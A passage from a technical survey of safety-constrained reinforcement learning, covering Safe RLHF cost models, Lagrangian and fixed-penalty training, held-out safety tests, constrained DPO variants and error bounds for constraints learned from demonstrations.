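The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless ones below it, so that 0 marks the boundary of what people accept.

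### Training with a multiplier instead of CPO

The original aim of Dai and colleagues was a hard constraint, with C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they replaced it with a constraint on the average:

E[ C(x, y) ] + m ≤ 0

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The designers choose the margin m, and a larger margin requires a lower average cost.

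Safe RLHF trains under this constraint with PPO-Lagrangian, not CPO. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes the same procedure, divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier changes the balance between help and harm without also making the updates larger. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, gives the rule for the multiplier:

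ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C

J_C is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. Because the rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ stays positive and changes faster when it is already large.

Without CPO, nothing bounds how far a single update can exceed the limit, and the model may produce more harmful responses until the multiplier rises enough to correct it. This is less serious than it would be for a robot, because the responses go to scoring models and labellers rather than the public. A greater concern is that the standard guarantee for Lagrangian methods covers an average over all rounds of training, while a developer releases the model from one round.

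In theory, CPO's bound would be much tighter here than for a robot, because with one response per prompt there are no later states for a changed action to alter. But if every token in a 200-token response becomes 5% more likely, CPO's weight for that response is about 17,000, and a batch with weights like that gives a very poor estimate. Treating each token as an action keeps the weights small, but a changed action can then alter later states again.

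### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected three to six responses per prompt, had people label them, retrained the reward and cost models, then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training data.

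The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also preferred the final model to Alpaca-7B. Its Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two models.

They also tried fixed penalties, with seven coefficients from 0.01 to 100. Coefficients of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality but worsened the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in evaluations by the language model GPT-4.

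The evidence for a large reduction in harm is good because people, not the cost model, made the final judgements. But some of the test prompts came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, so a new kind of attack could draw harmful answers more than 2.45% of the time. The method also covers only single exchanges, so it doesn't address a user who spreads a dangerous request over several messages. Even on familiar data, the cost model matched only 86% of the safety labels and 74% of the harm rankings in the last round.

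### Do rankings make safe responses look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the loss used to train the cost model is faulty. When people rank two safe responses, they have to rank one as more harmful. The ranking term then pushes that response's cost up, perhaps above 0, even though its label is safe.

In their example, the safest response has a cost of −0.9, and a second safe response is slightly worse. With K responses there are K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the number of comparisons per label grows with K. With five responses there are two comparisons per label, and the best-fitting cost for the second response is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

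This calculation differs from Dai and colleagues' published loss. It treats all ten comparisons as being between the same two responses, but counts each label only once. The published loss includes two label terms for every comparison, so the label terms increase as fast as the comparisons. If the second response has one label term for each comparison with the first, its best cost is −0.45, which is safe.

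More safe responses would not change this. If the highest cost among the safe responses reached 0, then for each comparison the label term would push it down with a strength of ½, and the ranking term would push it up with a strength of at most ½. The best-fitting cost for a safe response therefore can't rise above 0. A real network can still get safe responses wrong, because it can't fit each response separately and people's labels are noisy, but the number of comparisons doesn't explain these errors.

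### Trigger words and absolute labels

Pandit and colleagues also complain that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. One prompt asked how a character in a book could pick a lock. The response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting, but the Safe RLHF cost model still scored it as unsafe. The model also flagged a refusal to help someone get into government databases, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous".

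They replaced it with a cost model trained only on absolute labels, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The new model is a version of the chatbot LLaMA-2-7B, trained on 2,500 labelled responses. The labellers marked any response that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose seemed to be. For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained the new model on the Safe RLHF data and tested both on 1,000 examples.

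| Human label | Number of responses | Correct, Safe RLHF cost model | Correct, new cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 466 | 44 | 444 |
| Unsafe | 534 | 534 | 526 |

By these figures, the Safe RLHF cost model was 58% accurate, but Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% on their own test data. The model in the table flagged every unsafe response and nearly every safe one, a pattern that a badly placed threshold would produce. The table is therefore good evidence that the cost model was badly calibrated in the form that Pandit and colleagues used, but weak evidence that rankings caused the errors.

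The new cost model keeps the label terms of the earlier loss and drops the ranking term. Dai and colleagues had tried a very similar cost, the output of an ordinary safety classifier, and found that it reduced harm much less than a cost model trained with their combined loss. They explain that the rankings give the policy a direction for improvement, while the labels determine when the algorithm adjusts the multiplier. The two papers used different data and training objectives, so their results don't establish whether rankings are necessary.

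### What "certifiable" covers

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit d:

J(π) − λ · max( 0, J_C(π) − d )

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to cross the work area on 1% of trips, and each crossing gains 1 in reward. Under this objective, any λ above 1 makes the robot cross on exactly 1% of trips, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty above 1 would stop it from crossing at all. But λ has to exceed the gain, so a value that works on one task can be too small on a new one, as with an ordinary penalty.

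Theorem 4.1 is the certificate. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the best feasible policy earns a reward of at least 0. If rewards can be negative, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

For rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the corrected theorem requires λ = 400. When the researchers set λ to 30, all responses scored as safe, but the model became much less helpful. They chose a moderate value by experiment, without using R_max. In this example, even λ = 30 would guarantee a tolerance of only 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

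The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy. It bounds only the average learned cost, so it does not guarantee that an individual response is safe, or that the model will respond safely to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. The researchers counted these with the same cost model they had used to train CS-RLHF, so the comparison favours CS-RLHF.

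A test with human judges separated the effects of the two changes:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Each change helped by itself, and the two together helped far more. The prompts and the new cost model's training data both came from the researchers' own collection, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human judges favoured CS-RLHF over Safe RLHF only 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

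### How an average hides a harmful response

Suppose users send only two prompts, equally often. The model's response to the first has a cost of −3, and its response to the second has a cost of +2. The average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0, although every user who sends the second prompt gets a harmful answer. The model could become even more harmful on the second prompt and still meet the limit if it became cautious enough on the first.

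Even a limit of 0 allows this, because the Safe RLHF cost model gives negative scores to safe responses, so an extremely harmless answer about cooking can offset a harmful one about explosives. Adding a margin m of 1 would rule out this case, since −0.5 + 1 is above 0. But if the first response became safer and its cost fell to −5, the average would drop to −1.5 and the constraint would again permit the harmful answer.

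Costs between 0 and 1, as in CS-RLHF, reduce this problem but don't remove it. With a limit of 0.5, half of all responses could have the maximum cost.

The designers could instead count only the harm and constrain the average of max(0, C). In the example, this average is 1, so the violation is visible. A limit of 0 would forbid every response that the cost model scores as harmful. Pandit and colleagues chose not to enforce safety on each response during training, because the worst violation would dominate training and make it brittle.

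They apply such a rule after training instead. For each prompt, the model writes N responses, and a program returns the one with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ · max( 0, c(x, y) − d )

If at least one of the N responses is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. Good answers to other prompts can no longer compensate for a bad one. In a test with 80 prompts and ten responses to each, an expert judged 76 of the responses chosen with CS-RLHF to be safe, compared with 49 of those chosen with Safe RLHF.

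This rule depends on the cost model scoring each response correctly. It also returns a harmful response if all ten candidates are harmful. Designers could prevent that by adding a standard refusal to the candidates.

### Testing a model before releasing it

Even if the designers want to limit an average, they can measure it only on a sample of prompts. A model may meet the limit on its training prompts partly by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside before training and uses them for a final test.

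During training, the method adds a safety margin to the measured average cost. The margin grows with the spread of the costs and is more than twice as large as the one in the final test, because a model that only just meets the limit on its training prompts would often fail on new ones. The trained model then answers n held-out prompts. With an average cost of c̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test calculates

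U = c̄ + t · s / √n

At 90% confidence with a large sample, t is about 1.28. If U is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep the old model or collect more data.

For example, suppose the limit is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. With 400 held-out prompts, a model with an average cost of −0.2 just passes, because the margin is 0.19. A model with an average of −0.1 would need about 1,500 prompts to pass.

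The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This does not mean that 90% of responses are safe. If half of the 400 responses have a cost of −3 and the other half have a cost of +2, U is about −0.34, so a model that gives harmful answers to half the prompts passes. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but people searching for jailbreaks will not.

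The meaning of the limit is also unclear. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings and left out the safety labels. Rankings alone can't determine a limit, so a cost of 0 no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful. The test can be statistically sound and still certify a model against an arbitrary threshold. Restoring the label terms would fix this without changing the test.

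In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty successes barely rule out a failure rate of 10%, and the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch a bad model.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested five limits, from 0 down to −12, with one trial at each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the limits of −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with ties on the rest.

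### Training on the rankings directly

Safe RLHF requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular alternative to ordinary RLHF that doesn't need a reward model, and several groups have adapted it to constraints. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early attempt.

DPO uses a fact about training with a KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the original model π_ref. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

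r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in the ranking loss because the two responses being compared share the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace R with the logarithm in that loss and train the language model directly on the rankings.

A constraint complicates this because the policy should now maximise r − λc, and nobody has ranked responses by that combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve the problem with two models. They train the first, π_r, on the helpfulness rankings by ordinary DPO. The second, π, should be the best policy for r − λc. Combining the formulas for the two models gives

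c(x, y) = (β/λ) · log( π_r(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The cost of a response is thus reflected in how much less likely the second model is to give it than the first model is. The researchers substitute this expression into the ranking loss for harm and train the second model on that loss. With β = 1 and λ = 2, if one response has a cost 1 higher than another, its odds against the other fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from the first model to the second.

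To find λ, their full algorithm has people label a sample of the second model's responses as safe or unsafe in each round. It estimates the average cost from these labels, adjusts λ and trains again. At the end, it returns a model chosen at random from all the rounds. Du and colleagues prove that the excess cost approaches 0 as the numbers of rounds and labels grow, provided the rankings cover the kinds of responses the models may give. But the error term also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A ten-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already has about 10⁴⁵ possibilities, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how much data is enough.

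The tested versions are simpler than the algorithm in the proof. One fixes the multiplier λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it trades helpfulness against harm at a set rate and enforces no limit. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts λ using the published cost model from Safe RLHF. This stage adds less than an hour of training.

Both versions beat all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. On the test prompts from the Safe RLHF data, the final Safe RLHF model still scored higher. Dai and colleagues had trained the reward and cost models that produced these scores, which may have biased the results towards their own policy. Developers with little memory can reasonably accept the lower score, since the version with a fixed λ runs on one graphics processor, unlike Safe RLHF.

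Other variants differ mainly in how they avoid the search for λ. SafeDPO reverses the preference in pairs where people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then runs ordinary DPO. It requires only one trained model, but it did worse in Du and colleagues' experiments. SACPO trains for one quality at a time and needs the right multiplier in advance. Another approach calculates the multiplier from an explicit formula, then trains the model once.

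### Setting the multiplier after training

A similar formula makes it possible to leave the language model unchanged. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the constraint only when the model answers a prompt. Their method, LARA, still needs a trained reward model and cost model. It finds the multiplier from a small set of calibration prompts:

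1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the unchanged model and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each response a weight of exp( (r − λc)/β ) and compute the weighted average cost.
3. Raise λ if this average is above the limit, lower it if the average is below, and repeat.

The average cost never rises as λ rises, so the program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search interval, using the same sampled responses for every trial value. The designers then use r − λc to choose among several complete responses to each prompt, or to steer the model as it writes each token.

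Suppose a model gives two responses to a prompt equally often. The first has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and a limit of 0, the method finds λ ≈ 0.90. At that value, a policy that follows the weights gives the first response a third of the time, so its average cost is 0.

Choosing the best of N responses doesn't follow the weights exactly. The second response now has the higher score, so the program picks it whenever it is among the candidates. The average cost is 0.5 with one candidate and −0.25 with two. The multiplier is a well-founded setting, but because the average cost depends on N, the designers still have to measure it for the N they use.

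Steering token by token is less exact because the right probability for the next token depends on every way the response could continue. Chittepu and colleagues call their multiplier a heuristic when it is used this way. They report that choosing among complete responses worked best and gave results close to those of methods that retrain the model.

The method suits developers whose safety requirements change often, because a new limit requires only recalibration. However, the model has to generate several responses for every prompt. The constraint applies only to the average cost, and it may fail if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set. RAD, another recent method, constrains the whole distribution of costs but requires retraining the model.

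### How far this is from large commercial models

The training experiments described here used models released in 2023 and 2024 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They show that the methods can work, but not how the methods behave on the much larger models that companies now sell.

Among large developers, Meta came close to this approach in 2023 with Llama 2, which used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Chittepu and colleagues, in their HC-RLHF paper, describe the safety model as a constraint in one place and as part of a heuristic combination in another. Dai and colleagues compare Llama 2's method to a fixed penalty because people have to set the balance between the two scores by hand. By that description, Llama 2 had a learned measure of harm but no multiplier that adjusted automatically to meet a stated limit.

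## What the safety guarantee becomes when the constraint is learned

CPO and the Lagrangian methods limit the total cost, as measured by whatever cost function the designers give them. If the designers learned that function from the guides, the robot can stay within the learned limit throughout training and still cross the work area too often. How often depends on where the learned cost is wrong and how much time the robot spends there.

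### From the learned cost to the true cost

The link between the two costs is a short derivation from the definition of discounted cost. Let c be the true cost function and ĉ the learned one. For any policy π,

J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

J_ĉ(π) = E[ ĉ₀ + γĉ₁ + γ²ĉ₂ + … ]

Both averages are over the same runs, because changing the cost function doesn't change where a given policy goes. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

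J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) = E[ (c₀ − ĉ₀) + γ(c₁ − ĉ₁) + γ²(c₂ − ĉ₂) + … ]

The right-hand side is itself a discounted total, so it equals an average under the occupancy measure divided by 1 − γ. Let u(π) be the average of c − ĉ over the states and actions that π visits, in other words the average underestimate. Then

J_c(π) = J_ĉ(π) + u(π) / (1 − γ)

This is exact for every policy. Two more errors come in when the designers train with CPO. The policy may exceed the learned limit by some amount x, which Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues bounds, and the learned limit d̂ may differ from the true limit d. Altogether,

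J_c(π) ≤ d + (d̂ − d) + x + u(π) / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.99, the limit of 25 is correct and CPO meets it exactly. Underestimating the cost by an average of 0.01 per step adds 1, so the true cost can reach 26. An average underestimate of 0.2 adds 20, so the true cost can reach 45. If costs are at most 1 per step, the limit allows an average of 0.25 per step, but the robot in the second case can incur 0.45.

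For undiscounted costs over runs of fixed length, the number of steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). An underestimate of 0.01 per step then totals 10 over 1,000 steps. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt has no later steps, so the underestimate counts only once.

The error in the cost function is divided by 1 − γ, not by (1 − γ)² as in CPO's own bound, because the derivation compares two cost functions on the same policy.

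Because u is an average, overestimates in some places can cancel underestimates in others. This is acceptable for a soft constraint but not for a hard one. If learned costs are never negative and the limit is 0, the robot goes only where the learned cost is 0. Any true cost it incurs there has been underestimated, and there are no overestimates to cancel the error.

Errors in the learned constraint don't matter in states the policy never visits. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) makes a similar point about a controller that follows a given policy unless a constraint requires it to deviate. The constraint has to be accurate only in the part of the state and action space relevant to that policy. In constrained training, however, nobody knows this part in advance, because the learned cost influences where the policy goes.

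### Why training seeks out the errors

Suppose the learned cost is correct everywhere except at one corner of the work area, where it is 0 and the true cost is 1. In the data the designers used to check the network, 1% of steps are at that corner, so the average underestimate is 0.01. Because the corner is a shortcut and the learned cost there is 0, the trained policy spends 20% of its time there, which raises the average underestimate to 0.2. The excess grows from 1 to 20 even though the cost function hasn't changed.

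In general, if a policy visits no place more than κ times as often as the data do, the average underestimate over its visits is at most κ times the average over the data, counting overestimates as zero. In the example, κ is 20. If the policy visits a place that never appears in the data, no finite κ exists, and a low error on the data gives no assurance.

Random errors have a similar effect even when they average out to zero. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 streets, each with a true cost of 0.5 per step, and the learned costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest learned cost will typically be about 0.25. If the robot stays on that street for 100 steps, its learned total is about 25, but its true total is 50. It appears to meet its limit because it has picked the street whose cost was most underestimated.

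*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an example with only two actions to illustrate the problem for rewards. One action has a slightly higher estimated reward, but that estimate is far less certain. An algorithm that treats the estimates as exact will choose the action with the less certain estimate.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect for costs in SAC-Lag, which combines a Lagrangian with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns partly from runs recorded under earlier policies. A neural network predicts the total future cost of each action, and the policy chooses actions partly for their low predicted cost. Even if the prediction errors average zero, the lowest prediction tends to be too low. The network also learns partly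 from its own predictions for the next step, so an underestimate can spread to earlier states.

To find the true values, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the discounted costs. On both example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often broke its constraint. The simulator supplied the correct cost of every step, so the network only had to predict the total. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that policies exploit errors in predicted costs, but only indirect evidence about cost functions learned from people.

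Language models provide similar evidence about learned rewards. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), researchers have documented in several forms how training moves a model towards unfamiliar responses that score highly without being better. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes this to overestimated rewards. Underestimating the cost raises r − λc just as overestimating the reward does, so there is good reason to expect the same behaviour when a model is trained with a learned cost.

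Overestimates don't attract the policy in this way. For example, Pandit and colleagues warn that the Safe RLHF cost model can give safe responses costs that are too high. Errors like these make a chatbot less helpful, but they don't raise its true cost above the limit.

A new robot also changes which states the constraint should forbid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests collecting demonstrations from robots that move in different ways, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This would approximate the set of actual failure states, leaving out states from which only some robots can't avoid failure. The approximation depends on the robots being varied enough. If they all had bad brakes, the combined constraint would still forbid places where a robot with good brakes can stop in time.

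### When the constraint changes during training

So far the cost function has stayed fixed while the policy trained. But as Liu and colleagues describe, ICRL alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint in one round and break it in the next without changing its behaviour.

Suppose the robot is allowed to cross the work area on at most 1% of deliveries, but the first learned cost function gives crossing a cost of 0. The robot learns to cross on 99% of deliveries. The constraint update then raises the cost of crossing to 1, so the robot's expected cost rises from 0 to 0.99. With a step size of δ = 0.01, one CPO update can reduce crossings only to about 97.3% of deliveries. The robot needs around 20 updates to reach 1%.

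For most of these updates, no policy in the trust region meets the limit, so CPO takes recovery steps that Proposition 2 doesn't cover. After a smaller revision, the trust region may still contain a policy that meets the limit. Proposition 2's bound then applies to the next policy, although the current one already exceeds the new limit. CPO tends to train policies right up to the limit, so even a small increase in the learned cost of the states they visit can put them over it.

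The learned safety margin in the 2017 CPO experiments also changed at every update, but the true cost it was added to stayed fixed. When the whole cost function is learned, an update to it can show that the policy has been dangerous all along.

Designers can avoid the problem by inferring the constraint in a simulator, freezing it and starting the final training from a policy that satisfies it. They can also start with an upper bound on the true cost function and only ever lower its values. If the limit stays the same, a policy that was feasible before a revision is still feasible afterwards. However, the initial bound may be too high for the robot to do anything useful at first.

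### What the available guarantees promise

The methods described so far come with guarantees about different costs:

| Guarantee | Which cost it bounds | Main assumptions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's Proposition 2 | Learned cost, relative to the learned limit | Exact averages, and a policy within reach that meets the limit | After each update that has a solution |
| Game against the expert | True cost, relative to the expert's | The true cost function is in the family searched, and regret is low | After training, for at least one round |
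| Convex hull (CoCoRL) | True cost, relative to the true limits | Safe experts, exact totals and a complete list of features | For every policy inside the hull |
| Held-out test (HC-RLHF) | Learned cost, averaged over prompts | Enough test prompts, drawn from the same mix that users send | After training, for the model that passes |

CPO's bound and the held-out test leave out the term u(π)/(1 − γ). The 90% confidence reported by Chittepu and colleagues accounts for chance in the draw of test prompts but not for errors in the cost model. If the designers also had a 95% confidence bound on u, both bounds would hold together with at least 85% confidence, because the chance that either fails is at most 10% + 5% = 15%.

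Theorem 3.1 of Kim and colleagues concerns the true cost, but it measures safety relative to the expert. If the guides cross the work area on 5% of trips when the rule allows 1%, a robot that matches them breaks the rule too. Lindner and colleagues fix their hull before training starts, but CPO can violate this constraint like any other, so the robot may leave the hull while still learning.

None of the four guarantees covers a robot that learns a constraint and a policy together on real streets. The guarantee for RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method for learning from safe-or-unsafe labels, comes close. With perfect labels for every state and action, the learned cost is never too low, so u can't be positive. No real data set meets those conditions, so other methods try to measure how uncertain the constraint is.

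### Asking for a constraint with a stated confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets designers choose a confidence level λ (not the Lagrange multiplier), such as 90%. Its method, CA-ICRL, aims to return a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues start from the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, which estimates how feasible each run is on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpret this number as the share of people who would judge the run safe. They then replace the single estimate with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Its two parameters behave like counts of evidence for and against the run being feasible. The method takes a low value from this distribution, chosen so that the true share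 is at least that high with probability λ.

The table shows how this works for a run with no evidence against it.

| Demonstrations that match the run | Average estimate | Estimate at 50% confidence | Estimate at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At 90% confidence, the robot treats a route with one matching demonstration as probably forbidden and a route with a hundred as almost certainly allowed. Earlier methods that learned a distribution over constraints used only its average, so designers couldn't choose a stricter constraint when a mistake would be serious.

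In practice, runs seldom match exactly, so a network compares the new run with every expert run. For each pair, it outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as partial counts for and against. The method trains this network to make the demonstrations likely, as Anwar and colleagues do, but uses the low value in place of the single estimate. It then trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian and repeats.

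The designers can also use the method to decide whether they have enough demonstrations. They set a confidence level and the minimum reward they need. If the resulting policy earns less than that, they record more demonstrations, which allow a looser constraint at the same confidence.

### How well the confidence levels held up

The researchers tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots whose movements included random noise, and on a driving task based on recordings of German motorways. They repeated every experiment 50 times. With the confidence set to 70%, the share of runs with a violation was below 30% on every robot except Biased Pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, where all the methods did badly. CA-ICRL generally had fewer violations and earned more reward than the four methods they compared it with.

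Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues used 150 demonstrations to train at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on Blocked Walker, a two-legged robot that must not go too far backwards. Violations and reward both fell as the confidence level rose. With confidence fixed at 80%, going from 100 to 200 and then 300 demonstrations raised the reward, and violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases. They found that a confidence level of 70% to 80% usually gave the best balance between reward and violations.

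These experiments show that the confidence setting has the intended effect, but they are weaker evidence that its value is accurate. If a constraint is strict enough in 70% of cases, and every policy obeys the constraint it was trained on, the average violation rate can't exceed 30%. The claim therefore requires a rate of at most 30%, but an unreliable constraint could also produce one. An average of 30% could also mean that three robots in ten cross the work area on every delivery and the other seven never do.

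The confidence also applies to each run separately, so with 20 independent routes at 90% confidence each, the probability that all 20 estimates are low enough is only 12%. Training then favours the routes that look safer than they are, as in the example with 100 streets. The Beta distribution also comes from a trained network, and its confidence levels are not guaranteed to be right in unfamiliar places.

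The researchers tested this on 500 simulated runs, half of which broke the rule. On four of the five robots, the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of VICRL, an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints. On the fifth, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they still can't guarantee a policy will respect the true constraint. The method is also slow, because it compares every run of the policy with every demonstration. The experiments on simulated robots took about 80 hours on two large graphics processors.

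Designers should also check which direction makes a constraint stricter. The paper's example is a minimum gap d between cars, chosen so that the true minimum safe gap is at least d 90% of the time. This is backwards, because a car that keeps a gap of d is safe if the true minimum is *at most* d.

### How much exploration would bound the error

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) bounds the error for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The agent knows the reward but not how its actions change the state. It explores the environment and observes what the expert would do in each state it reaches.

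Many cost functions can explain the same expert, so the method recovers all of them as a set instead of choosing one. It classifies every action in every state:

- An action that the expert takes has the same expected total cost as the expert's policy.
- An action that would earn more reward than the expert's policy, but that the expert never takes, must have a higher expected total cost.
- An action that the expert never takes, and that would earn no more reward, has no higher expected total cost.

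For the delivery robot, the short route must have a higher cost, while the third route stays allowed because the guides had no reason to take it. The method therefore avoids one cause of over-conservative constraints, but it can also allow forbidden places. The analysis requires either a hard constraint or an expert who always takes the same action in the same state.

Two things can make the recovered set wrong: the agent's estimate of how the world responds and its estimate of what the expert does. Both improve with the number of visits N(s, a). Yue and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the cost is at most

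σ · √( ℓ / 2N(s, a) )

Here ℓ grows only logarithmically with the number of visits and the size of the problem. The factor σ depends on the discount factor, the largest possible reward and the smallest difference in reward the method must detect.

According to the published lemma, this holds for any pair of cost functions, one from the true set and one from the estimated set, which can't be right. With a hard constraint, doubling all the costs (capped at their maximum) gives another function in the same set, and no amount of exploration makes the two equal. The earlier lemma it builds on supports a weaker claim, that every function in the true set has at least one close match in the estimated set. So even a perfect estimate of the set doesn't identify the true cost function.

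Yue and colleagues also show that if two cost functions differ by at most e on every state and action, any policy's expected total costs under the two functions differ by at most e/(1 − γ). This bound is the worst-case version of the derivation above. To keep the difference in total cost below ε, the agent has to explore until the error is below (1 − γ)ε for every state and action.

BEAR and PCSE are two proposed ways to explore. BEAR uses the error bound as a reward, so the agent learns to seek out places where the cost is most uncertain. PCSE explores only with policies that might be optimal, meaning those that earn enough reward and stay close enough to the estimated limit. It therefore spends less time reducing errors that no good policy would encounter.

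For BEAR, the number of samples grows in proportion to

σ²SA / ( (1 − γ)² ε² )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The formula hides a much stronger dependence on the discount factor, because σ itself contains 1/(1 − γ)². Altogether, the number of samples grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ).

Consider a grid with 100 cells and four actions, costs and rewards between 0 and 1, and a smallest reward difference of 1. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the error bound requires about 340 million visits to each cell-action pair, or more than 130 billion steps in total. At γ = 0.99, it requires almost two million times as many visits. The agent would never need that much data in practice, but designers can't use the theorem to decide when the agent has enough.

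The experiments were much more encouraging. On four small grids where the agent's actions had random outcomes 5% of the time, both methods performed nearly as well as an expert who knew the constraint. PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies tested, including random exploration and one that favours varied behaviour. PCSE also recovered useful constraints in a continuous maze.

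On two of the grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because the method left out some forbidden cells that had no effect on the expert's best route. The omission is harmless for the recorded task, but a robot with a new reward might enter one of those cells, and Yue and colleagues leave transfer to later work. The guarantee also applies only once exploration has finished. BEAR may send the robot into the work area because the cost there is uncertain, so designers would have to explore in a simulator.

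### Training under a pessimistic cost

If designers can judge how large the underestimate is likely to get, they can lower the limit to compensate. With γ = 0.99 and a true limit of 25, an underestimate of up to 0.05 per step adds at most 5 to the discounted total, so they can train with a limit of 20. An underestimate of 0.2 would require a limit of 5, and one of 0.25 would require a limit of zero.

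*AutoCost* (2023) tested negative cost limits on agents that were supposed to have no violations. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward fell significantly in both cases. A sum of non-negative costs can never be below 0, so many of CPO's updates probably aimed only to reduce the cost. The negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian, so lowering the limit is not a reliable remedy for every algorithm.

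A lower limit also makes the robot equally cautious about familiar and unfamiliar places. Wu and colleagues instead add a larger margin where the cost is less certain. They train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and replace the predicted cost with

average of the predictions + k · standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose five networks predict future costs of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the same action. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.3, so with k = 2 the pessimistic cost is about 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. When the networks agree, the pessimistic cost stays close to the average. In both example tasks, using k = 2 turned SAC-Lag's severe underestimates into approximate upper bounds.

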